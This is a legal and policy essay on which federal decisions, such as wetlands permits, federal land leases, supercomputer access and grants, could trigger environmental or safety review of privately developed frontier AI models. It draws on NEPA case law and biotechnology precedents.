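# Which federal actions could trigger review of privately developed frontier AI

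## Why federal environmental review misses private AI development

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Its best-known product is the environmental impact statement, a long public document that describes how a project such as a dam, highway or pipeline would affect its surroundings and what the agency could do instead. Governments have since copied the idea for other subjects, including privacy and criminal sentencing, and over the past decade several scholars have proposed a version for algorithms.

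The legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact assessments help most when a project's effects on society are hard to measure, when its builders could estimate those effects but have too little reason to, and when the public has no other way of finding out. Frontier models (general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) fit this description fairly well. But developers, the companies that train these models, mostly use private money and private computers, and NEPA puts no duty on a private company. Anyone who wants a similar review of a private model therefore has to find a hook (lawyers also call it a nexus), meaning a federal decision or transaction to attach the review to.

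### What an agency has to do

Suppose a company needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill wetlands on a site where it wants to build a data centre. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, describes four stages between a permit application like this and a full impact statement.

The Corps first decides whether NEPA covers the permit. In principle, the law applies to any environmentally significant project that needs a federal permit, uses federal money, or is on or affects federal land. There are exceptions, such as when another statute already requires the agency to do a comparable environmental analysis.

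Next the Corps checks whether the permit falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that an agency has found normally have no significant effect on the environment. If it does, the review ends unless there are extraordinary circumstances, such as the extinction of a species (Froomkin's example).

Failing that, the Corps writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of the likely effects and the alternatives. If the assessment ends in a "finding of no significant impact", the review is over unless somebody sues. Otherwise the Corps must write a full environmental impact statement, which covers the project's effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently commit. The public and other agencies comment on a draft.

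By Froomkin's account, perhaps one in a hundred projects that reach the assessment stage go on to a full environmental impact statement. Many applicants promise to reduce the damage so that the agency can find no significant impact and end its review there. Critics call this an evasion. Defenders reply that the law is working, since fear of a full statement has pushed the applicant into a better design. Froomkin thinks there is too little follow-up to tell who is right, because in many cases nobody knows whether the applicant kept the promise.

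An agency that completes the review may still approve a harmful project. According to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*, no one has ever won a challenge to the substance of an agency's decision under NEPA. In May 2025 the Supreme Court called the law "purely procedural" in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* and told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study. A plaintiff who wins on procedure gets an order for the agency to redo the review, which delays the project. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued government-wide rules for the process in 1978 and rescinded them in 2025, which leaves the statute, the case law and whatever procedures each agency keeps.

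NEPA's duty of environmental review stays with the federal agency. An applicant's consultants may draft the statement, but the agency has to defend it in court. Ellis and Smith (1988), in *The Limits of Federal Environmental Responsibility and Control*, stress that NEPA neither requires nor authorises federal review of private decisions as such. Congress never explained why, so they infer its reasons. Soon after NEPA, Congress passed a series of laws that set specific limits on private industry, which companies can plan around. In their view, NEPA's open-ended weighing of effects and alternatives suits the government's own decisions but fits a market economy badly.

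### Which actions count

Everything in the first stage turns on the phrase "major Federal action". Congress defined it in June 2023, in a provision that now stands in the U.S. Code at 42 U.S.C. 4336e(10). It means an action that the agency carrying it out determines to be "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". Seven exclusions follow:

- a non-federal action "with no or minimal Federal funding", or with "no or minimal Federal involvement where a Federal agency cannot control the outcome";
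- general revenue-sharing money that gives the agency no responsibility for policing how the recipient spends it;
- loans, guarantees and other financial help, where the agency lacks sufficient control over the later use of the money or the effect of the action;
- certain business loan guarantees from the Small Business Administration;
- civil and criminal enforcement cases;
- agency decisions whose effects fall entirely outside United States jurisdiction;
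- decisions in which the agency is following its statute and has no discretion.

The first of these excludes most private AI development from review. A developer that trains a model with its investors' money, on computers it owns or rents, receives little or no federal funding, and no federal agency can control the outcome.

That exclusion probably doesn't exempt privately financed projects that need a federal permit, although the "or" joining its two halves could be read literally to exempt every privately financed project. As Ellis and Smith explained long before the 2023 text, an agency's issuing of a permit is itself federal action, whoever pays for the construction. The word "determines" may matter more in practice, because it gives the agency the first say on whether its own action counts, and after *Seven County* a judge is likely to treat that view with respect. Courts have long disagreed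 about how much federal control is enough.

Two other exclusions may exempt an export licence whose effects fall wholly abroad and a federal loan to a chip or data-centre project that gives the government too little control.

### Where federal decisions fall in the making of a model

To build a frontier model, a developer first buys specialised chips in very large numbers, or rents them from a cloud company that has bought them. The Commerce Department decides whether to license exports of the most capable chips to certain countries, but a company buying them for its own use inside the United States ordinarily needs no federal permission.

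The data centre that houses the chips may need a federal decision, but this is far from certain. If the site is on federal land, an agency has to grant a lease or similar right. If construction would fill protected wetlands, the Army Corps of Engineers has to issue a permit. If the same building is on dry private land, the main permissions will come from the county and the state. Even a required federal permit may cover only part of the project. Ellis and Smith describe a 1987 appeals court ruling that a permit to discharge pollutants did not make the construction of the whole plant federal.

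Training comes next, and can take months. The developer uses a program to adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. It then trains the model further on human judgements of its answers and on tasks where a computer can check the result. No federal agency has to approve this stage, although it produces most of the model's abilities, including any dangerous ones.

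The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test whether the model could help someone cause harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models, but it does so by agreement with developers and issues no permit.

Developers usually release a model either by offering hosted access, where customers use it over the internet and the weights stay on the provider's servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Neither ordinarily requires a federal licence within the country, though export law can apply once controlled technology reaches foreign nationals. A federal agency may later buy access to the model, which is a federal decision, but by then the model exists and other customers may already have it.

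Federal decisions therefore mostly concern construction, cross-border trade and government purchasing. Training and release, when a developer determines what a model can do and who can use it, normally involve no federal decision.

Environmental review may also come too early to assess the models. The U.S. Code defines a "proposal" as an action an agency is actively preparing to decide on, at a stage when the agency "can meaningfully evaluate its effects". An official may consider a wetlands permit for a data center years before anyone has designed the many models it will run over its life.

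### Effects on the physical environment

Even if a federal action required an agency to prepare a full impact statement for a data centre, the statement would not cover most of what worries people about frontier AI. The leading case on this limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a serious accident while the other was down for refuelling. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, a residents' group argued that NEPA required it to study the psychological harm of living beside the plant and the damage to the surrounding communities. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

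The Court read "environmental" to mean the physical environment, so an agency need only study effects that have a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in that environment. A risk of an accident is not such a change, because by definition the accident has not happened yet. Distress caused by the risk is even further removed from a physical change. The Court gave the example of federal rules so strict that they drove perfectly adequate hospitals out of business. Many people might die as a result, but NEPA would still not require an impact statement about those deaths. The Court wrote that "the gravity of the harm does not change its character." It added that whether a new technology is worth its risks may be an important question of public policy, but is not NEPA's central concern.

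*Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* (2025), in *Natural Resources & Environment*, notes that data centres use significant amounts of energy and water. An agency reviewing a data centre would study both, but under the Court's reasoning it would have no duty to study whether a model trained there could write malicious software or put people out of work. Those harms may be far larger than a strained aquifer, but their size would not create a duty to study them.

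A footnote in the Court's opinion leaves some room to argue that some AI harms belong in an impact statement. The case concerned effects caused by the *risk* of an accident. The justices wrote that effects of an accident itself were "an entirely different case", and the Commission had in fact studied several possible accidents at the plant. If a model helped someone release a pathogen or sabotage a chemical works, air, land and water would physically change.

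The best argument for bringing a model's abilities under NEPA is that someone could misuse the model to harm the environment, for example by poisoning a river. This argument probably fails for a data-centre permit. After the Army Corps of Engineers lets a developer fill a wetland, the data centre must be built, a model must be trained and released, and a criminal must decide to misuse it before the harm occurs. *Seven County* makes that chain of causation harder to defend. The Supreme Court held that the agency approving an 88-mile railway out of the oil-rich Uinta Basin did not have to study the extra drilling at one end or the refining at the other. As Behimer and Courchesne explain, the Court treated projects separate in time or place as breaking the chain of causation, and the agency had no authority over the drilling or refining anyway. The Corps has no authority over the training of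 AI models either. The argument would be stronger if the federal action were itself the training or release of a model, because that would remove most of the steps between the action and the harm.

### Who proposed impact statements for algorithms

The first scholars to adapt NEPA to information technology ran into the same obstacles. Froomkin wanted to require anyone, including companies, planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces to publish a "privacy impact notice" first, and to let them be sued if the notice was inadequate. He saw that NEPA reaches private projects because many other statutes require permits for them, and that private data collection requires no comparable permit.

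He considered having the Council on Environmental Quality redefine pollution to include the destruction of privacy. NEPA's language is broad, and the Supreme Court had already read "air pollutant" in the Clean Air Act to include greenhouse gases. But he conceded that nothing suggests Congress had more than physical harm in mind, and that many private projects would still escape review because they need no permit that would trigger it. He concluded that full coverage needed new legislation. The regulatory route looks worse now than it did in 2015, because a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that the Council had no power to issue binding NEPA rules, and the Council withdrew its rules the following year.

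Later authors mostly began with public bodies, where the trigger for review is easier to find. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed that police departments write "algorithmic impact statements" before adopting software that predicts crime. Departments would compare alternatives, including not using the software, and take public comment on a draft. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, offered a framework for public agencies more generally. In both cases, the public body's decision to use a system can trigger the review. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) used impact statements as a model for documenting AI systems, but argued that the documents must be updated as the systems change. Selbst had listed the static nature of impact statements among the common criticisms of NEPA.

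By 2021 Selbst had turned to private developers, observing that companies build almost all AI systems privately and secretly, including those that governments use. He expected companies to comply half-heartedly. He thought their desire to make money and avoid liability would weaken any requirement to design better systems, but that the records they had to produce could still inform later policy.

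### What a hook can do

People who talk about a federal hook for AI review can mean quite different things by it.

A federal action such as leasing land for a data centre might trigger NEPA itself, if the agency has enough control over the project and no exclusion applies. The public would then get a useful study of power, water and land, but for the reasons above it would contain little or nothing about the model.

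A federal action that triggers environmental review can also be used to require a review designed for AI. For example, an agency granting a lease could require the tenant to test any frontier model trained on the site for dangerous abilities and hand over the results. *Metropolitan Edison* does not prevent this, because it limits what NEPA requires and the condition does not rest on NEPA. The condition needs another legal basis, because NEPA does not broaden an agency's substantive powers, as the court held in the 1987 discharge-permit case that Ellis and Smith discuss. The agency's own statute must therefore allow it to require such tests. The condition also binds only developers who want the lease, and a developer with private land and private money can decline it.

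Looking for a federal action that could trigger review still helps show where Congress would have to create a new duty. No such action occurs when a training run starts or when a model is released. Selbst suggests that regulators look for "pause points" in development, stages at which a company could hand over information without much disruption. The end of a training run might be one, and the decision to release a model might be another. Developers can currently pass both without requesting anything from a federal agency.

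## How courts decide whether a private project is federal enough

Dealing with a federal agency doesn't by itself make a developer's project federal, and judges have never agreed on a formula for when it does. The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama admitted in 1994 that it had no clear standard, as Judge Abudu pointed out in her dissent from the Eleventh Circuit's *Friends of the Everglades, Inc. v. Secretary* (2026). In practice the cases turn on four questions, which are easiest to take in this order:

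1. Has a federal agency decided something? NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts review only a "final agency action". The agency must have finished deliberating, and its decision must change someone's legal rights or duties.
2. Did the agency have a choice? If a statute obliges officials to approve anyone who meets a fixed list of conditions, an environmental study could not change their answer, and NEPA does not require one.
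3. Can the agency control the outcome? It needs some power to stop or reshape the project itself. Power to inspect the result, or to set standards for its later use, may not be enough.
4. Is the federal money more than minimal? Courts have long treated funding as a sign of federal control. Since Congress wrote a definition into the statute in 2023, funding may also be a requirement in its own right.

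A case normally ends if the court finds that the agency decided nothing or had no choice. The law is less settled on how federal control and federal funding combine, and the most important recent ruling on that question concerns a detention centre in a wetland.

### A state-built detention centre

In June 2025 Florida's emergency-management director took over a small training airport in the Everglades and, about a week later, opened it as a detention centre for immigrants. State employees and contractors built it with state money. Federal immigration officials inspected the finished site against their detention standards and then began bringing people there. Hundreds of state officials and contractors worked at the site each day, alongside four federal officers. Florida planned to seek federal reimbursement.

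Nobody had written an environmental review. Two environmental groups sued, the Miccosukee Tribe joined them, and in August 2025 a district judge ordered the state to stop building and wind down the site. An appeals panel suspended that order two weeks later, and on 21 April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order by a vote of two to one.

Chief Judge William Pryor, writing for the majority, found no final agency action. The challengers had attacked the construction of the centre, but Florida had built it. They argued that the federal government had requested the centre and promised to pay for it, but a request binds nobody until someone acts on it, and a promise to pay is not a decision to disburse money. Florida had itself chosen to comply with federal detention standards. The agreements that deputise state officers to enforce immigration law appeared to be within the homeland security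 secretary's discretion, which courts cannot review. The majority also held that these elements did not amount to a federal decision when taken together.

Pryor then turned to the 2023 definition, which excludes a non-federal project if it lacks federal funding or federal control. He took the "or" literally, so such a project counts as federal only if it has both. He found that the federal government did not control the centre. Florida chose its size, builder and materials, and could have handed the site over to hurricane relief without any federal official being able to object. The federal government did have to approve the site before anyone could use it for immigration detention, but Pryor held that approving a use is different from controlling a project. He wrote that an office building does not become a federal building because it has to comply with federal disability law. Because the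 majority found no federal control, it did not decide whether the centre was federally funded.

This reasoning weakens the argument that federal standards can trigger review. Under it, a developer that trains a model to federal security specifications in the hope of winning a federal customer would still be running a private project.

Judge Abudu thought the majority had rewritten "substantial" control to mean "complete and forevermore". She reasoned that only the federal government may detain people for immigration purposes, so Florida's officers were acting as federal deputies, at federal request, and the centre could not have operated as a detention centre without federal authority. In her view, the possibility that Florida might later withdraw did not reduce the federal control it accepted while it took part. She has a point about how the centre was run, but her argument is weaker on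 who decided to build it. It would also do little to show that a private AI project is federal, because training a model is not a federal function and a company needs no delegated authority to do it.

The ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and it may matter less for projects that need a federal permit. The challengers in that case attacked the construction itself. When a company needs a federal permit, challengers can instead attack the permit, which is the agency's own act. Pryor distinguished actions that an agency carries out from non-federal actions, and applied his money-and-control rule only to the second kind. A developer's lawyers would still argue that a privately financed data centre fails the funding half of the rule whatever permits it needs. Anyone planning a challenge or designing a trigger for review should therefore base it on the federal decision and avoid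 claiming that the whole private project has become federal.

### Money that arrives after the work

The case then went back to the district court, where Friends of the Everglades and the Center for Biological Diversity filed their *Amended and Supplemental Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) on 12 August. The complaint gives one side's account, but much of it rests on dated documents that the groups obtained through public-records requests.

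The groups allege that on 20 June 2025, three days before Florida took the airport, the homeland security department's top lawyer promised by email to "work out a method of partial reimbursement". Florida sent the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) a first application by 4 July and a formal one on 7 August, during the court hearing. Government lawyers still kept relying on a sworn statement from 2 July that Florida had not applied. The panel that suspended the district judge's order in September gave that point heavy weight. By the end of September, FEMA had sent an award letter for $608 million. The groups also say that officials removed references to construction costs from the grant documents, apparently to avoid an environmental review.

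FEMA paid the first instalment in May 2026, about three weeks after the appeals court ruled that no agency had yet acted to fund the centre. In June Florida's governor announced that the centre held no detainees and that the state was dismantling it.

If these allegations hold up, the challengers will have a much easier time on the question of federal funding. An award of $608 million is not minimal, and paying it is a federal agency's decision. Federal control would be harder to show, because a grant made after construction gave no federal official a say in how Florida built the centre. Government lawyers had told the appeals court that they intended to comply with NEPA before granting any money. Even if they had, the review would have taken place after the pavement was laid.

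The same thing could easily happen with AI. A company can train a model with its investors' money and receive federal money later through a contract or grant. A review tied to the payment would come after the training run, however large the payment was.

### A technology programme that was federal from the start

The broadest reading of NEPA for new technology comes from a 1973 case about nuclear power. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission set out to develop the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Commission accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each major test plant, but resisted writing one for the whole programme, which it called too speculative to assess. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). No court had previously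 considered whether NEPA covered research and development programmes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973).

There was little doubt that the programme was federal, even though private companies were also putting large sums into it. The Commission ran it under its own ten-volume plan, and President Nixon had made a working demonstration plant by 1980 a national goal. Congress had authorised the first plant by statute and was paying for much of it. Federal spending on the programme reached $130 million in the 1972 fiscal year, and the Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion in future.

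The judges went further than they needed to. They reasoned that an agency acts whenever its decision allows someone else to affect the environment, as when it leases land or licenses a plant. Developing a technology that power companies will later use has the same effect, because nobody can build the reactors until the technology exists. They also saw research spending as a capital investment that creates pressure to use whatever it produces. By the time a technology is commercially ready, so much money has gone into it that a review is unlikely to change the decision to use it.

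Much of this could describe frontier AI, where developers spend heavily on training before they know exactly what a model will be able to do, but in 1973 the investor was the government.

The court also had to decide when the Commission should write its statement. Too early, and the authors would be guessing. Too late, and the important choices would already have been made. "NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy," wrote Judge J. Skelly Wright. He proposed weighing four things:

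- how likely the technology is to succeed commercially, and how soon;
- how much anyone knows about its effects and the alternatives;
- how far current spending is closing off other options;
- how severe the environmental effects would be if it succeeded.

All four favoured an immediate statement. The Commission had said it could not see far enough ahead to describe the programme's environmental effects, but it had already published a cost-benefit analysis that ran past 2000 and used its forecasts to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Wright thought an agency that could predict benefits that far ahead could make a similar effort to predict the harms.

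That is still a good answer to people who forecast a technology's benefits in detail and call its risks unknowable, but much of the ruling's legal basis has gone. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains, the Supreme Court refused to let judges use a balancing test of this kind to decide when an environmental impact statement is due, and held that the duty begins when an agency has an actual proposal. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), the Court held that an agency's request for funding is not a "proposal for legislation", which removed one of the two grounds on which the breeder programme had needed a statement. The other ground, that a large programme run and funded by an agency is itself a major federal action, is still usable. It would help someone who wanted a review of a government project to build a frontier model, but would be of little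 use against a private laboratory that merely benefits from federal research.

### The gap that gene-splicing exposed

Genetic engineering is a closer parallel to private AI. It began in publicly funded laboratories and moved into companies, but the government's safety rules still applied only where there was public funding.

Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, traces the rules to scientists' worries about an experiment that Paul Berg planned at Stanford in 1971. Berg meant to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects a common human gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after a cancer researcher warned that the result might escape and spread. He and other leading scientists then called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest work, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California drafted safety guidelines. The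 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, published its own version the next year.

If an institution received even one NIH grant for gene-splicing research, the NIH guidelines covered all of its gene-splicing research. The only penalty for breaking the rules was losing NIH money. The guidelines did not apply to companies that took no NIH money, and Congress considered bills to extend them to private industry but passed none. According to Howland (1987), in *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products*, people widely believed that most companies complied anyway.

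By 1983, scientists at the University of California wanted to run an outdoor test of bacteria they had altered to protect crops from frost. NIH approved the experiment, which would have been the first deliberate release of an organism made by gene-splicing. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several others. In May 1984, a district judge blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release. In February 1985, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. It kept the block on the California experiment until NIH completed a proper environmental assessment, but lifted the wider ban as too broad.

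The challengers easily showed federal action because NIH had to approve the experiment and had done so. NIH's expert committee had reviewed the proposal, but Howland explains that the judges found no formal environmental assessment in the record and did not accept the committee's review as a substitute.

A company doing the same thing with its own money could legally proceed without the federal review that a university scientist needed, and the district judge's order specifically exempted private firms. Two companies are thought to have suspended their field tests voluntarily. The foundation then went back to court, arguing that NIH had an enforceable policy of regulating industry. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that in June 1985 the judge found "no legal grounds to compel NIH to regulate private firms", because NIH asked them only to comply voluntarily.

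### Permits from older laws

Pesticide law closed part of that gap. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had power over any substance intended to prevent or control a pest, and from 1984 it applied that power to genetically engineered microbes, including frost-inhibiting bacteria. In February 1985 the EPA told Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, that it needed a permit to test its own frost-inhibiting bacteria outdoors.

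The agency took public comments and sent the company's data to outside reviewers, who looked at whether the bacteria would spread, outcompete natural strains or cause disease in plants. The permit, which EPA (1985) announced that November, allowed a test on 2,400 strawberry plants covering a fifth of an acre. It required a strip of bare soil around the plot and an EPA observer at the test. EPA later discovered that the company had already tested the bacteria on a rooftop, so it revoked the permit and fined the company. The company eventually regained approval and ran the test. NIH had no comparable power over companies it did not fund.

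EPA issued the permit without a NEPA impact statement. Courts generally excuse EPA from writing one for decisions like this because its own process already weighs environmental harm. The review took place under the pesticide statute. The foundation challenged the permit and lost when the court held that EPA had complied with that statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

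The Department of Agriculture used a different statute and did bring private companies under NEPA review, without any new act of Congress. Its plant-pest law expressly covered only imports and movement between states, but the department's lawyers argued that they could reasonably read its powers to include release into the environment. From 1987, companies needed a permit to release many engineered organisms. The department allowed itself up to 120 days for each application so that it could prepare an environmental assessment.

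I would not count on AI following the same path. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes creative readings of old laws riskier. Those laws also fit AI less well.

An engineered bacterium sprayed on strawberries to stop frost is arguably a pesticide, and pesticide law already required permission before use. No federal statute requires permission before a company releases a general-purpose model, so agencies have no obvious law to extend to such releases.

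A government-wide policy would not trigger review by itself. In 1986 the White House published a framework dividing biotechnology among the existing agencies, and the Foundation on Economic Trends challenged its definitions. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Johnson* (1986) records that the court found no rulemaking to review, only guidance that each agency might use differently. Challengers had to wait for the agencies to issue their own regulations.

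### Why a thin hook has become weaker

A federal decision is a thin hook for review if it touches only a small part of a private project, such as one permit for a corner of a data-centre site. Two Supreme Court decisions and the loss of the government-wide NEPA rules have made thin hooks less useful.

In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency is not the legal cause of an effect under NEPA if it has no power to prevent that effect. The president had decided to lift a long-standing ban on Mexican trucks operating throughout the United States, and a federal safety agency wrote rules for registering and inspecting them. Challengers wanted the agency to study the pollution from the extra trucks. The Court ruled that it did not have to, since the law required it to register any carrier that met the safety and insurance requirements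 and it could not have kept a truck out because of its exhaust.

The same reasoning would apply to an agency that had to issue a permit to any data centre that met water-quality standards. The agency could not deny the permit on the basis of the AI models inside, so it would have no duty to study them.

A filing requirement is an even weaker basis for requiring federal review. *Major NEPA Cases*, a digest of court rulings, describes *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association* (1976), in which property developers had to file a disclosure statement with the federal housing department. The disclosure took effect automatically after 30 days unless it was incomplete or inaccurate, and the Supreme Court held that the department did not need to write an environmental impact statement first. A law that only required AI developers to register their models would probably not trigger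 review either.

*Seven County* (2025), the Utah railway case, limits what a review must contain once something has triggered it. *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction* (Thomas, 2025) reports that appeals courts soon relied on the decision to reject challenges to gas pipelines, and that one extended it to the shorter environmental assessments.

Deference can also help an agency that wants to conduct a broader review. Dobkin (2025) notes in *NEPA Narrowed* that the Court left agencies discretion over how far to pursue indirect effects. Courts would probably defer to an agency that chose to study the power stations serving a data centre, but it would be hard to force an agency to study them if it declined. Where federal involvement in a project is slight, review therefore depends heavily on whether the responsible officials want it, and a new administration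 can replace them.

The Council on Environmental Quality added to this dependence when it withdrew its NEPA rules in 2025. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, considers that year's cutbacks the most consequential in the law's history. The 1978 rules expressly counted projects that agencies regulate or approve as federal actions, and challengers could cite them against any agency. Without those rules, a permit that triggers review at one department may not do so at another.

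### Five questions for any hook

NEPA is therefore unlikely to produce a review of a private model's dangers. The cases are still useful for judging other kinds of review, such as safety testing that an agency requires as a condition of a licence or lease. Any proposed trigger should face five questions, and a bad answer to one can be enough to defeat it, even if the other answers are good.

1. Is there a discretionary decision? An official must be deciding something and must be free to decide it either way. A request to a developer does not qualify, and neither does a registration that takes effect by itself.
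2. Can the agency refuse, or attach conditions? Conditions are often worth more than a bare power to refuse. Officials will rarely block an entire data centre because nobody has tested a model, but they might well require the test.
3. Does the decision come before the step that matters? Which step matters depends on the danger. If the worry is public misuse, a review before release may be early enough. If it is that someone could steal the weights, or that the developer could misuse the model internally, the review has to come before or during training.
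4. Which developers does it reach, and can they decline it? A company could escape the NIH rules by taking no NIH money. A hook that depends on a benefit is only as strong as developers' need for that benefit, and the most reckless developer may be the one that turns it down.
5. May the agency lawfully ask about model risks? This power has to come from the agency's own statute, since NEPA does not supply it. EPA could ask whether engineered bacteria would spread because pesticide law was already concerned with that kind of harm. An agency that manages wetlands or federal buildings would have to show why its statute lets it ask whether a model can help someone write malicious software.

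## Federal computing, land and money

A federal agency can offer an AI developer time on a government computer, a lease of government land, or money. Of the actions that could trigger review of a model, these are the closest to those that trigger review under NEPA. An official decides who gets the benefit and can usually refuse it or attach terms. The main doubt is whether any frontier developer needs the benefit enough to accept a review of its models in return.

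### Government computers

The Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, at national laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne near Chicago. Outside researchers compete for time on many of them. Those who will publish their results normally pay nothing, while a company that keeps its results private pays the full cost.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to combine the Department of Energy's computers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The department was to draw up standard agreements with outside partners on matters such as cybersecurity and who owns the results. The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

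The department could make safety testing a condition of these partnerships, but the developers don't rely on the laboratories to train their models. El Capitan, the government machine that ranked as the world's fastest in 2025, draws about 30 megawatts. OpenAI has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Ohio (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*), more than 250 times as much. The laboratories do have things that developers can't easily buy, such as unpublished scientific data and staff who know how nuclear weapons work. A developer would lose more by giving those up than by giving up the laboratories' computing, but it could continue training without them.

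The National AI Research Resource is a weaker basis for review. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024 to give university researchers and teachers computing time, data and models. Frontier developers mostly take part as donors. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in credits for its models. Conditions on access would therefore apply to academics, and a developer that disliked a condition on donors could stop donating.

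An agency that wanted to make access to federal computing a trigger for review could copy the broad reach of the NIH gene-splicing rules. A Genesis agreement could cover every frontier model a partner trains, wherever the training happens. An agreement limited to work done on federal machines would miss almost all of those models. But a broader condition also gives a developer more reason to refuse the agreement.

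Neither programme is likely to lead to much environmental review, because letting someone use an existing computer hardly changes the physical environment, although building a new one might.

### Leases of federal land

A data centre on federal land needs the government's permission for as long as it stands there. In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as suitable for rapid data-centre construction, and it later invited companies to develop four of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It has since added a site in Ohio. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for a site in Tennessee.

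| Site | Private developer of the site | Planned data-centre capacity | Latest reported position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary | 10 gigawatts, including private land nearby | OpenAI to rent about 8 gigawatts |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 gigawatts | Brookfield chosen in July 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 gigawatt | Negotiating a phased lease in July 2026 |
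| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None settled | Proposals not accepted |

ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) cites an industry rule of thumb that one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at Paducah above $100 billion, all of it private, and names no AI developer as a customer.

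In October 2025 the Air Force also invited proposals for data centres on about 3,100 acres at five bases.

The leasing statutes give officials considerable discretion over lease terms. The energy secretary may lease unneeded property at sites that are closing or changing use, and may set the terms the secretary considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest. The law on military leases is similar. Even after *Loper Bright*, a court would probably accept that protecting model weights from foreign theft falls within "national security", because Congress expressly left that judgement to the secretary. A condition about job losses or biased answers would be harder to defend on national-security grounds and would have to rest on the "public interest".

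OpenAI is the only frontier developer with a large announced commitment at one of these sites, and it is doubtful that its project depends on federal land. Officials broke ground in March 2026 at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, and a Department of Energy fact sheet describes a lease of land there to an SB Energy affiliate for the campus. But in its notice to the Permitting Council, the federal body that coordinates large permits, SB Energy located the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the plant. The company requested help with an Army Corps permit but not with any Energy Department approval.

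According to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), SB Energy's securities filing lists 17 buildings, each with its own lease involving an OpenAI affiliate, and the company expects a substantial majority of them to stand outside the department's land. A condition that applied only to the federal land could therefore miss most of the computers.

### What a site review covers

Leasing federal land for a data centre should trigger NEPA review. The agency is deciding what to do with its own property, and it can refuse the lease or control what the tenant builds. None of the exclusions in the 2023 definition of "major federal action" obviously applies. The agency may need only a short environmental assessment, but it must consider the building and its power supply.

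NextEra Energy plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at or near the Paducah site, where the department is still treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. ABC News reports that the department expects the clean-up to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. A study of the gas generation and the contamination would help people living nearby, but under *Metropolitan Edison* it would not have to cover what a model trained at the site could do.

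The Army Corps permit for filling streams and wetlands has already changed the project in Ohio. In late September 2026, the Permitting Council recorded a delay because SB Energy had redrawn the project area to avoid a cultural site. The company's application now covers less than 500 acres, down from more than 1,000 (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). SB Energy gives several reasons for dropping the land, including wanting to keep its parcels together, and still plans 10 gigawatts in the county.

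So federal permitting probably helped protect a cultural site. The Permitting Council (2026) had described the project in June as a "frontier training AI data center", so officials knew that a developer would train frontier models there. None of the reported changes concerned those models.

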